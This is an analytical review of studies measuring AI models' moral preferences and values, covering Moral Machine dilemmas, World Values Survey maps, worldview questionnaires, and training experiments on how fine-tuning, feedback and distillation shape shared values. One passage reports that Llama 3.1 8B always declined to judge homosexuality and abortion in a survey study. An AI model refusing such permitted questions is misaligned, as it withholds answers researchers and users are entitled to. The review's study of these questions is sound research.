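Language models read a written version of each dilemma and must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Their answers are stated preferences. In the scaling study, each model judged 10,000 dilemmas, or 5,000 if it reasoned before answering. If the 10,000 dilemmas were split evenly among the six contrasts, the standard error of a weight such as age would be at most about 0.025, so sampling error has little effect on the estimates. But guessing on half the dilemmas would halve a model's weights, however many dilemmas it judged.

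### Distance from the human average

Takemoto combines the nine differences between a model and people into one distance:

D = √( Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)² )

Here mᵢ is the model's weight for attribute i and hᵢ is the human weight. If a model's weights match people's on seven attributes but are 0.3 too high on one and 0.4 too low on another, its distance is 0.5.

A model with no preferences, choosing by coin flip, would give every attribute a weight of zero. Its distance from human preferences would be about 1.1 to 1.2, based on rounded human weights from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), an earlier test of 52 models.

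### A slow decline with size

Across the 75 configurations, distance falls with the number of parameters S roughly as a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79, which is a cut of about 21 per cent. Doubling the size cuts the distance by only 7 per cent, and halving the distance takes about a thousandfold increase. The coefficients of Takemoto's simplest statistical model give these typical distances:

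| Parameters (billions) | Typical distance from people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |

A typical model with one billion parameters is therefore further from people than a coin flip is, and one with ten billion is about as far as a coin flip. Random answers alone can't explain why the smallest models are further away than a coin flip, so these models must have some systematic preferences that differ from people's.

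Some of those preferences may come from misreading the dilemmas. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often wrongly answered that fewer people would die. Larger models' preferences may be closer to people's partly because these models misread the dilemmas less often.

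The fit has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of the distance. Even after allowing for model family, a typical configuration's distance is above or below the trend by a factor of about 1.25, which is about the effect of a tenfold change in size. A model with ten billion parameters that does fairly well for its size is thus about as close to people as a typical model with 100 billion. Size is a poor guide to which of two particular models is closer to people, even though it describes the trend in a large sample.

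Takemoto prefers the power law to a logarithmic curve because it has a higher R² (0.50 versus 0.47). But the two values aren't directly comparable, because the first measures fit to the logarithm of the distance and the second measures fit to the distance itself. The data are stronger evidence that the distance declines slowly than that it follows a power law.

### Model families, release dates and reasoning

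The apparent effect of size could be due to something else, such as the methods of the companies that build large models. Takemoto therefore fits a mixed-effects model that gives each family (DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other") its own starting level and slope. With added controls for release date and reasoning, the exponent is −0.12, slightly steeper than before. In every family, distance tends to fall as models get larger.

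This is fairly good evidence that the trend doesn't come from one developer's models. It is weaker evidence that size is the cause, because the larger models may also have had more careful training, as in *Utility Engineering*. The "Other" group combines companies as different as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the parameter counts for their models are outside estimates. The 75 configurations also include successive versions of one model, and the same model with reasoning on and off, so they are not 75 independent cases.

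Release date has no significant effect once the statistical model accounts for size (p = 0.76). Takemoto cautions that 95 per cent of the models he tested came out in 2024 or 2025, which makes a change over time hard to detect. In the study of highlighted sentences, by contrast, recency mattered more than size.

Configurations that reason before answering are closer to people, especially the smaller ones. The fitted coefficients imply these effects:

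| Parameters (billions) | Change in distance with reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | −30% |
| 10 | −20% |
| 100 | −9% |
| 1,000 | +4% |

The last figure is probably no different from zero. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of what reasoning adds. In the ladder experiment, too, the smallest GPT-5.4 model gained the most from reasoning.

The models' training data may also include writing about the Moral Machine. Takemoto argues that the models can't have memorised his dilemmas, because he generated them from a huge number of combinations. But a model that had never seen those dilemmas could still have learned the widely reported finding that people spare the young, and larger models probably retain such findings better.

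### Exceptions and exaggerated preferences

The 2023 study covered only four models, too few to show a trend. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave a usable answer to about 80 per cent of the dilemmas. Takemoto left out the 13-billion-parameter version because it answered almost none.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that larger open-source models had preferences closer to people's, but with clear exceptions within model families. Llama 3.1 8B favoured saving smaller groups, with a preference weight of −0.3, although most Llama models, including smaller ones, favoured larger groups. Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, belonged to a group that reversed three human preferences by favouring passengers, less fit people and people of lower status, but Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest, did not. Updates could also change a model's preference weights drastically. Early versions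 of Gemini 1.5 Flash had a weight of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and a later version had a weight of 0.7.

Many models share people's preferences in an exaggerated form. The table gives approximate weights for people and for the GPT-4 family.

| Whom the chooser favours | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
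| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over less fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's preferences differ in direction from the human average only on fitness. Its differences on these six preferences alone put it about 0.8 from that average, mostly because it has stronger preferences in the same direction. In 2023, Takemoto described such choices as "uncompromising" and suggested that training may reward models for confident predictions.

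"Exaggerated" is a fair description relative to the human average, but may not be relative to individual people. If 80 per cent of people always save the human and 20 per cent always save the pet, the average weight is 0.6, even though each person's weight is 1 or −1. As with the everyday dilemmas, the comparison is between one model's answers and those of many people who disagree with each other.

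A model can therefore approach the average by becoming less decisive. If it chooses at random on a third of the dilemmas, a weight of 0.9 drops to 0.6, which is the human value for sparing humans over pets. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) tests a related idea and finds that adding randomness inside models while they answer brings their choices significantly closer to people's. As with raising the temperature, a closer match to people doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

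### What the human average leaves out

The average combines people with different priorities. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their Moral Machine preferences:

- The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young is much weaker than that of the other clusters.
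- The Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. It has a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

If one region had a weight of 0.3 for youth and another had 0.7, a model with a weight of 0.5 would match their average but differ from each region by 0.2.

The average doesn't weight every region equally either. These 130 countries each had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, who chose to take part. Awad and colleagues think their sample resembles internet users interested in driverless cars. Takemoto acknowledges that most of the preferences come from Western countries, and that the models might show a different trend if he compared them with the preferences of a particular region.

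The Moral Machine's format may also inflate the human weights, because people who want to treat both groups equally have to pick one. Takemoto notes that when other researchers added a neutral option to similar dilemmas, a significant proportion of people chose it.

The human average would be a questionable moral standard even if it were perfectly representative. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving stated in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people based on personal features such as age. A model that followed this rule by giving no weight to age, sex, fitness or status, and matched people on everything else, would be about 0.62 from the rounded human weights, only slightly less than the 0.71 of a typical model with 1,000 billion parameters. Its refusal to discriminate would count as an error. Takemoto accepts that closeness to the average is not a universal moral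 standard, but also calls the trend evidence of more reliable moral judgement.

### Whether larger models are closer to one another

The closer two models are to the human average, the less they can differ from each other. Two models that are each 1.39 from the average can be up to 2.78 apart, while two that are each 0.71 from it can be at most 1.42 apart. Within those limits, models can still become less alike as they approach the average.

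Suppose people's weight for youth is 0.5, and four models match people on everything else. Two small models both have a weight of −0.2, so they are identical to each other and 0.7 from people. Two larger models have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so each is 0.4 from people, but they are 0.8 from each other.

The distance between two models depends on how far each is from people and on the angle θ between the directions in which they differ from people:

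(distance between models)² = D₁² + D₂² − 2D₁D₂ cos θ

If the typical angle stays the same as models grow, models will approach one another at the same rate as they approach people. They will converge faster if the larger ones increasingly differ from people in the same direction. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favour humans over pets more strongly than people do, which is some evidence of a common direction. On other attributes, capable models differ from people in opposite directions. For example, Claude 3 Opus favours passengers, while GPT-4 favours pedestrians.

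Takemoto also reports that larger models cluster more tightly around the fitted trend, but this is not evidence of value convergence. He judged the spread by looking at the graph and reports no statistical test. The graph also shows each model's distance from people, not from other models. The two larger models in the example above would sit at the same height on it, even though they disagree about how much youth matters.

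He offers two possible explanations for the smaller spread. Large models may be approaching a common moral profile that reflects the variety in their training data, or each may be becoming more consistent without sharing the others' values. He has published all nine weights for every configuration, which could help researchers decide between the two explanations. They could calculate the distance between each pair of models and check whether it falls with size, both across developers and within families.

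## The World Values Survey given to models

The World Values Survey has mapped people's values in about 100 countries since 1981. It covers religion, abortion, trust, happiness and other subjects, a far wider range than the Moral Machine's nine preferences about car crashes. Researchers can put its questions to language models to see which countries a model's answers resemble and how much the models differ from each other. People disagree about these questions, so agreement among models is harder to attribute to comprehension alone than agreement about the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*.

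### The two axes of the map

The survey's best-known product is a map that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, from traditional at the bottom to secular at the top. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) associates survival values with economic and physical security, conformity, and distrust, and self-expression values with autonomy, tolerance, and political participation.

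Studies of models usually use ten questions, which *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) divides between the two axes roughly as follows:

| Axis | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular | Importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, obedience and faith or independence |
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness, trust in people, homosexuality, signing petitions, security or self-expression as a priority |

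Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map from the average answers of 88 countries. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation between countries. The two main sums, PC₁ and PC₂, become coordinates:

x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01

Both sums are zero for the average country, so its position is (0.38, −0.01). Nguyen and Ahmad apply the same weights to a model's answers. The map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so models with the same position can still answer some questions differently.

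A country's position on the map is an average over people who disagree, as are the human weights in the Moral Machine. A model can therefore be further out than every country even if its answers are common in some of them.

### The Economist's test of 25 models

In June 2026 The Economist gave the survey to 25 advanced models from the United States, China and Europe. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian account of the test, all but one are in the self-expression half of the map. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash are even further out than Sweden. The exception is Talkie, a model trained on text published before 1931, which is more conservative and less secular than the others. Even Talkie is less traditional than Latin American and African countries, and none of the models reflects those countries' values.

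Newstream's Czech account, *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, adds that a DeepSeek model is the most secular of all and that GPT models are more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

The models also differ widely from one another. Tunguz, an investor who discussed the magazine's chart on his blog, calls OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 "near-twins", but he places DeepSeek R1 and the later DeepSeek V4 Flash at opposite ends of the secular axis. He places Grok apart from the rest, as the most traditional. He read these positions off a chart, so only the large differences are reliable. Il Post describes Grok 4.2 as the most conservative model in the test and DeepSeek V3.2 as an unusually conservative Chinese model.

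### Far from people and far from one another

Models can differ from people in the same direction and still differ from one another. If m̄ is the models' average position and c is the average country, the squared distances between models and the average country split into two parts:

average of |mᵢ − c|² = |m̄ − c|² + average of |mᵢ − m̄|²

The first part is the displacement that the models share, and the second is the variation among them. For the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, the formula gives these results in squared map units:

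| Axis | Shared displacement | Variation among models |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | 6.7 (78%) | 1.9 (22%) |
| Traditional to secular | 0.4 (9%) | 3.8 (91%) |

Whether these models cluster depends on the axis. They all lean strongly towards self-expression, but they differ widely on religion and tradition. The newer models The Economist tested lean secular as a group, yet the two DeepSeek models are far apart on that axis.

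### Dispersion and distance across 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of a shared core. The researchers sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people who took the survey between 2017 and 2022. They converted all the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as power, security and benevolence, instead of using the two-axis map.

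They report two main measures. Dispersion is how widely a model's answers scatter around their average. Distance is how far that average is from the average of all human respondents. It is calculated over the ten values in the same way as Takemoto's distance over nine preferences. For comparison, the average distance for humans is 0.527.

| Model | Dispersion | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
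| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.480 | 0.608 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.128 | 1.505 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.221 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.210 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.069 | 0.766 |

Zhang and colleagues also compare models with whole countries, using a distance that takes account of both averages and spreads. For a single value, its square is

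(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Most models are further from their closest country than any two countries are from each other, and about 92 per cent of the squared gap comes from the difference in averages. Eleven of 21 models also vary less than the population of any country, which is unsurprising for repeated answers from a single model.

They conclude that highly capable models "crystallize" into a stable, concentrated core of values, while smaller models' values are scattered. Their published figures support the claim that models' values are distant from people's much better than the claim that a core forms. The models they call closed-source frontier have a higher average dispersion than the mostly smaller open-source models (0.159 against 0.110), and their distances from people cover a wider range (0.536 to 1.505, against 0.410 to 1.146).

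Zhang and colleagues argue that the smaller models' low dispersion is misleading, because each model is consistent around a different centre. That is fair, but the larger models' centres are not close together either. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human average and Doubao is 0.536, so they are at least 0.969 apart, nearly twice the human figure of 0.527.

The paper's other evidence for a core is that most frontier models resemble the same human type. Zhang and colleagues sort people into five types, and nine of the twelve closed-source models are closest to the rarest, which covers 10.5 per cent of respondents. People of this type score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But six of those nine models are GPT models, and the other six closed-source models split evenly between this type and one that values authority. Six of the ten open-source models also share a type, so they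 are not much more scattered than the closed-source models on this measure.

### Shared beliefs about the world

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked about beliefs instead of moral priorities. They tested eight models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model answered two psychological questionnaires ten times, with every question in a new conversation.

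One questionnaire has 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means animate and purposeful. On average, the models score lower than the 5,171 human respondents did on all four scales, and they vary less than people do. But Claude Opus 5 scores close to the human average on three of the scales. The human respondents were volunteers and mostly American, so the gap may not hold for people in general.

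The other questionnaire has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, free will and the source of morality, with 119 possible positions. The models are unanimous on 53 of these (45 per cent), meaning that every model chose the position every time or no model ever did. This count overstates the number of separate agreements, because if all the models pick the same one of four exclusive options, that choice counts as four unanimous positions. The questionnaire also has no human results for comparison, so the study can't show that people would agree less.

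Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that two answers to the same question from one model differ 13 per cent of the time on average, while answers from two different models differ 22 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between models is therefore no larger than the variation within a single model. Some differences are consistent, though. For example, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorse collectivism.

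The study is better evidence that models share an outlook than that they share values, because two models could both believe the world is dangerous but rank outcomes differently. A base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within or just below the human range on all four scales, which suggests that post-training is one source of the gloomier answers.

### Questions, wording and language

The choice of questions can change which model looks unusual. Grok 4.2 was the only model in The Economist's test to deny that stricter gun control would make the United States safer. But when the Washington Post asked chatbots about US politics, 40 per cent of Grok's answers were left-leaning and 33 per cent right-leaning, according to Il Post. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, Grok and four other systems all reached the same conclusion on nine of ten polarising statements. At least some of the statements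 concerned factual questions, such as whether climate change is a hoax, and models can agree on those without sharing values.

The wording of the instructions also affects a model's position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad tested neutral, friendly and combative instructions, each in ten versions. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries are from one another. It moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1. Two models refused so many questions that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place them. One, Llama 3.1 8B, always declined to judge homosexuality and abortion.

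All of these instructions also described the model as a human, and some specified an average or typical one. The model's answers might then be predictions of what people believe, which could differ from the answers it would give as an assistant.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compare the noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

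Here σ_seed is the variation between repeated answers, σ_prompt the variation between wordings, and σ_models the variation between the models' average answers. The ratio is above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations, and for six of the ten questions put to GPT-4o. The paper treats answers with a ratio above 1 as too noisy to support claims about a model's cultural position.

A high ratio on this test can result from agreement between models as well as from unstable answers. Suppose one model's answers vary by 0.3 points between repetitions and 0.5 between wordings. If the models' averages vary by 2 points, the ratio is 0.4. If the models come to agree more and their averages vary by only 0.4 points, the ratio rises to 2, even though that model's answers are as steady as before.

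Rewording doesn't always have a large effect. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 statements about the world, the scores changed by an average of only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. They tested newer, mostly larger models and didn't give them a new role or tone. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes shifted many of its answers on the longer questionnaire.

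The Economist asked its questions in English, and other languages might produce a different map. Il Post describes a study in Nature that tested models in 38 languages. In the languages of countries with less press freedom, answers were closer to the local government's positions than the same models' answers in English.

### Developer, generation and capability

Models from the same developer are not reliably close together. The positions that Nguyen and Ahmad publish give these distances:

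| Pair of models | Developers | Distance in map units |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B | Same | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Same | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Different, both American | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B | American and Chinese | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o and Yi 6B | American and Chinese | 0.5 |

A change of tone can cause shifts much larger than the two smallest distances, so those distances don't establish a close resemblance. The gap between the two Qwen models is too large for tone alone to explain. A developer's country is also a poor guide to a model's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models using the World Values Survey and a moral questionnaire, and reports that US values persist in the Chinese models. A researcher interviewed by Smith School of Business looked at a different set of values and found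 that Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek, from three different countries, all put more weight on following rules, while Grok and Llama favoured self-direction.

These surveys also don't show that models become more alike as they become more capable. The three proprietary models on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, which include the strongest in the sample, are 3.6 units apart on average, compared with 3.1 for the seven open ones. Three models are too few to rule out convergence, especially with this much noise. The Economist tested more models, but most were advanced, so a trend with capability would be hard to detect. The two models it placed beyond Sweden are both from their developers' lighter, faster ranges, so the most extreme models are not the largest.

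Within the Qwen2.5 family, dispersion falls from 0.210 to 0.069 as size increases from 3 to 14 billion parameters, which fits the finding that larger models answer more consistently. Distance from people rises and then falls. Dispersion increases from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, although Zhang and colleagues claim that successive generations become more concentrated.

The surveys therefore support a claim narrower than value convergence, namely that models from rival developers tend to differ from most people in the same direction, at least on self-expression. The two DeepSeek models are a particular problem for the attractor explanation, which holds that greater capability draws models towards certain values, because the later model ended up at the opposite end of the secular axis from the earlier one. The shared-training explanation fits this change more easily, since a company can alter its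 data and methods between releases.

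## Training experiments on where shared values come from

To find out where models' values come from, several research groups have trained models themselves and measured how their answers changed. Under the shared-training explanation, models from rival developers could come to match in several ways:

- They learn from overlapping web text during pretraining.
- Their developers use similar example answers in post-training.
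- The feedback on their answers rewards the same qualities.
- They train on text that other models wrote, as in distillation, where a "student" model learns from a "teacher".

The experiments provide the most evidence about example answers and distillation, and the least about web text, because none repeats pretraining with different data.

### Example answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They began with supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For this stage they used two datasets that were not meant to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

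At regular points during training, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The researchers measured how much the average probability of each stance had changed.

Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability was already near its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The smaller Qwen model also became largely neutral with WildChat and more supportive with Alpaca. The datasets lean the same way, as 72.3 per cent of the WildChat examples related to the test questions are neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca are supportive.

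Base models from two companies moved in the same direction when trained on the same examples, and a single base model moved in different directions when trained on different examples. This is close to a direct test of the shared-training explanation. But the agreement can be shallow. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62 per cent were refusals, so the models partly learned to avoid taking sides. Two models that both decline to answer don't necessarily share a view.

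### Feedback

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually apply preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies where one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tested three preference optimisation algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two widely used public datasets and reported "minimal to no" change in the models' stances. The preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually take the same side and differ mainly in style, tone or length, so training on them teaches a model little about which side to take.

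The paper's figures are less clear-cut than this summary. On one of the datasets, SimPO raised supportive answers on climate action by 27 points and on immigration by 18. The rise on immigration is larger than the 15 points from supervised fine-tuning with Alpaca, which the paper treats as an important effect. No algorithm changed answers on abortion by more than 13 points. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary feedback changes stances less than WildChat does, but not the claim that it barely changes them.

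To test what happens when the replies do differ in values, the researchers had a Qwen model write one reply for and one reply against a position, for 9,453 prompts. They then marked either all the supportive replies or all the opposing ones as better. For the smaller Llama model on immigration, the result depended on the algorithm:

- PPO changed almost nothing. It maximises a reward minus a penalty, β × (distance from the starting model), and the penalty kept the model close to where it began. Lowering β allowed larger changes.
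- DPO, which directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, increased support by 53 points when supportive replies were marked as better. When opposing replies were marked as better, the model moved only part of the way.
- SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred reply is ahead by a set margin, increased support by 15 points.

Feedback can therefore make rival models more alike if the replies differ in values and the raters at each company favour the same side. Some of this feedback comes from reward models, programs trained to predict human ratings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests. Reward models matched the average ratings less well when people considered the replies about equally good. A reward model that scores one of several equally good answers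 higher will train assistants to prefer it. This would cause convergence only if different companies' reward models favoured the same answers, which the study doesn't test.

### Lopsided data and the order of training

A set of example answers may lean towards one group's opinions without anyone intending it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied this lean deliberately. They took questions from US opinion surveys that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching one group ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

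Three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) were each post-trained in five separate ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning. One ended there, and the other four added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others.

The main measure is the agreement score:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

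Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. Suppose 70 per cent of the training answers match the Democrats' majority answer, and the trained model gives the Democrats' answer on 82 questions and the Republicans' on 18. Its agreement score is 0.82, so training has amplified the Democratic lean in the data by 12 percentage points.

All three models amplified the training data's lean on questions that the data covered in different words. Averaged over the five kinds of training, the amplification ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. Training that ended with GRPO amplified the lean least. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the amplification, although their answers still followed the balance of the training data.

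The models' answers also shifted on questions that the training data didn't cover, but usually by less than the slant in the data. Training on opinions about one set of questions therefore influences answers to others, so two developers could produce similar models from different examples.

Amplification can make models' values more alike or more different. If one company's data favour a view 70 per cent of the time and another's favour it 90 per cent of the time, both models may give that view nearly every time. If the two companies' data favour opposite views, each 55 per cent of the time, the models may differ more than the data do.

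Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a preference after a model had learned it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data returned the Llama model to equal agreement with both parties, whatever its starting point. When the last stage was DPO, balanced data left most of the preference in place, and in some training sequences that included GRPO, no data mixture removed it. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that early example answers have a lasting influence.

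The influence of the first training stage can remain hidden when models give the same answers. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models that favoured the Democrats after two stages, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39 per cent of questions, while those that had favoured the Democrats from the start switched on only 14 per cent.

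### Training on other models' outputs

In the WildChat and Alpaca experiments, Meta's and Alibaba's base models picked up the leanings of the answers they were trained on, which OpenAI's models had written. But the data included opinions, so the result doesn't show whether training on ordinary technical work would also pass on values.

Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of Llama teachers that had opposite preferences, such as one that favoured Democratic answers and one that favoured Republican ones. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard benchmarks, covering common-sense language puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on the teachers' answers and measured the difference in agreement scores between the two students in each pair.

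The students differed in the same direction as their teachers for every training method, benchmark, pair of groups and student family, though the effect was weakest for Qwen. The effect also occurred with different answer formats, including written solutions to mathematics problems, so the students weren't just copying a habit of choosing certain option numbers. The experiment doesn't explain how a mathematics solution carries a political preference.

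Distillation could therefore make rival models similar even if a developer removed every opinion from the data. However, the researchers chose teachers with strong, opposite preferences and compared their students with each other. This is a good way to detect an effect, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary assistant's values would pass to a student. Companies also publish little about their training data, so it is unclear how much proprietary models learn from their rivals' outputs.

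### Post-training that moves models in different directions

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that turning base models into assistants doesn't always change their values in similar ways, although it should if all developers used similar post-training. They asked models whether to follow a cultural norm or a personal preference in situations where the two conflict. For example, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host or start while the food is hot.

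The assistant version of Llama allowed personal preferences more often than its base model did, and Qwen's moved slightly in the same direction. The assistant versions of DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm. Among the assistants, Llama allowed personal preferences most often, and Mistral almost always followed the norm.

The results for base models may not measure their values. Liu and colleagues' three base models picked the first option in at least 94.9 per cent of forced choices. Borah and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so a base model with such a strong position bias would appear to choose the norm half the time. Any change after post-training would then show only what the assistant prefers. The finished assistants would still differ from one another, which is evidence against a uniform effect of post-training. The comparison covers only small open models,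 and larger companies may follow more similar practices.

### Do different models write the same things?

Open-ended writing offers another way to study similarity between models, because a request such as one for a metaphor about time has many good answers and no correct one. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. A separate program turned each reply into a list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the lists, as Mazeika and colleagues did for utilities.

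Average similarity between different models' replies to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both wrote advertisements containing the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers call this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". They don't determine its cause but suggest shared data sources or contamination with text from other models.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to judging a similarity of 0.8 against the figure of about 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests, because any two sensible answers to one request will share a subject, vocabulary and format. They therefore compared pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified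 the ideas.

Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2 per cent in the original study, even with a setting intended to increase variety. The original rate is about two to three times the rate for replies with different ideas, so the better baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity. However, the 61.2 per cent figure comes from repeated replies by the same model, so it is evidence that models repeat themselves. For pairs of different models, the lowest average, 0.71, is about what one would expect from replies with different ideas.

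Counting the metaphors gives clearer evidence of strong agreement between models. The original paper describes two main groups of replies about time, one centred on a river and the other on a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 replies that the original team had collected from 43 models. It found that 90.2 per cent used a river metaphor and only 3.3 per cent used weaving, so the description of two groups was wrong. In a new sample of 750 replies from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5 per cent used a river metaphor.

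Time is a favourable example, because it drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might vary little too. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether the hivemind is real.

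### Tracing the sameness to base models

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which this sameness appears. They tested models from two open families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, after each stage of post-training. Replies were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. Largely the same requests produced the most uniform replies at each stage.

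For most requests, the average similarity was above 0.7. This is close to the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for replies with different ideas, so the scores alone are weak evidence that replies share the same ideas. The paper's experiments with metaphors are more convincing because they count the images that models use.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format "[subject] is a [image]" but did not include the five subjects in the test. The model still favoured one image for four of the five, which suggests that the preferences came from pretraining.

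They then added a single metaphor for each subject to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of replies. When it used the model's sixth most common image, the figure was only 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after seeing it five to seven times.

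Base models also showed clear preferences without fine-tuning when told to complete a metaphor in a prompt that began with "Sure! Happy to help." The table gives each model's most common image and the percentage of its replies that used it.

| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87) | Thief (85) | Thief (76) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51) | Shadow (30) | Shadow (37) |
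| Language | Bridge (21) | Bridge (56) | Bridge (43) |
| Hope | Light (33) | Candle (29) | Lighthouse (34) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30) | Blanket (31) | Ghost (16) |

All three models have the same most common metaphor for doubt and the same one for language, and their most common metaphors for hope are related. This is the most direct evidence here that models from different developers can come to resemble one another before post-training. But the base models' metaphors were more varied with a plainer prompt, so the prompt that imitates an assistant seems to bring out a narrower part of what they learned.

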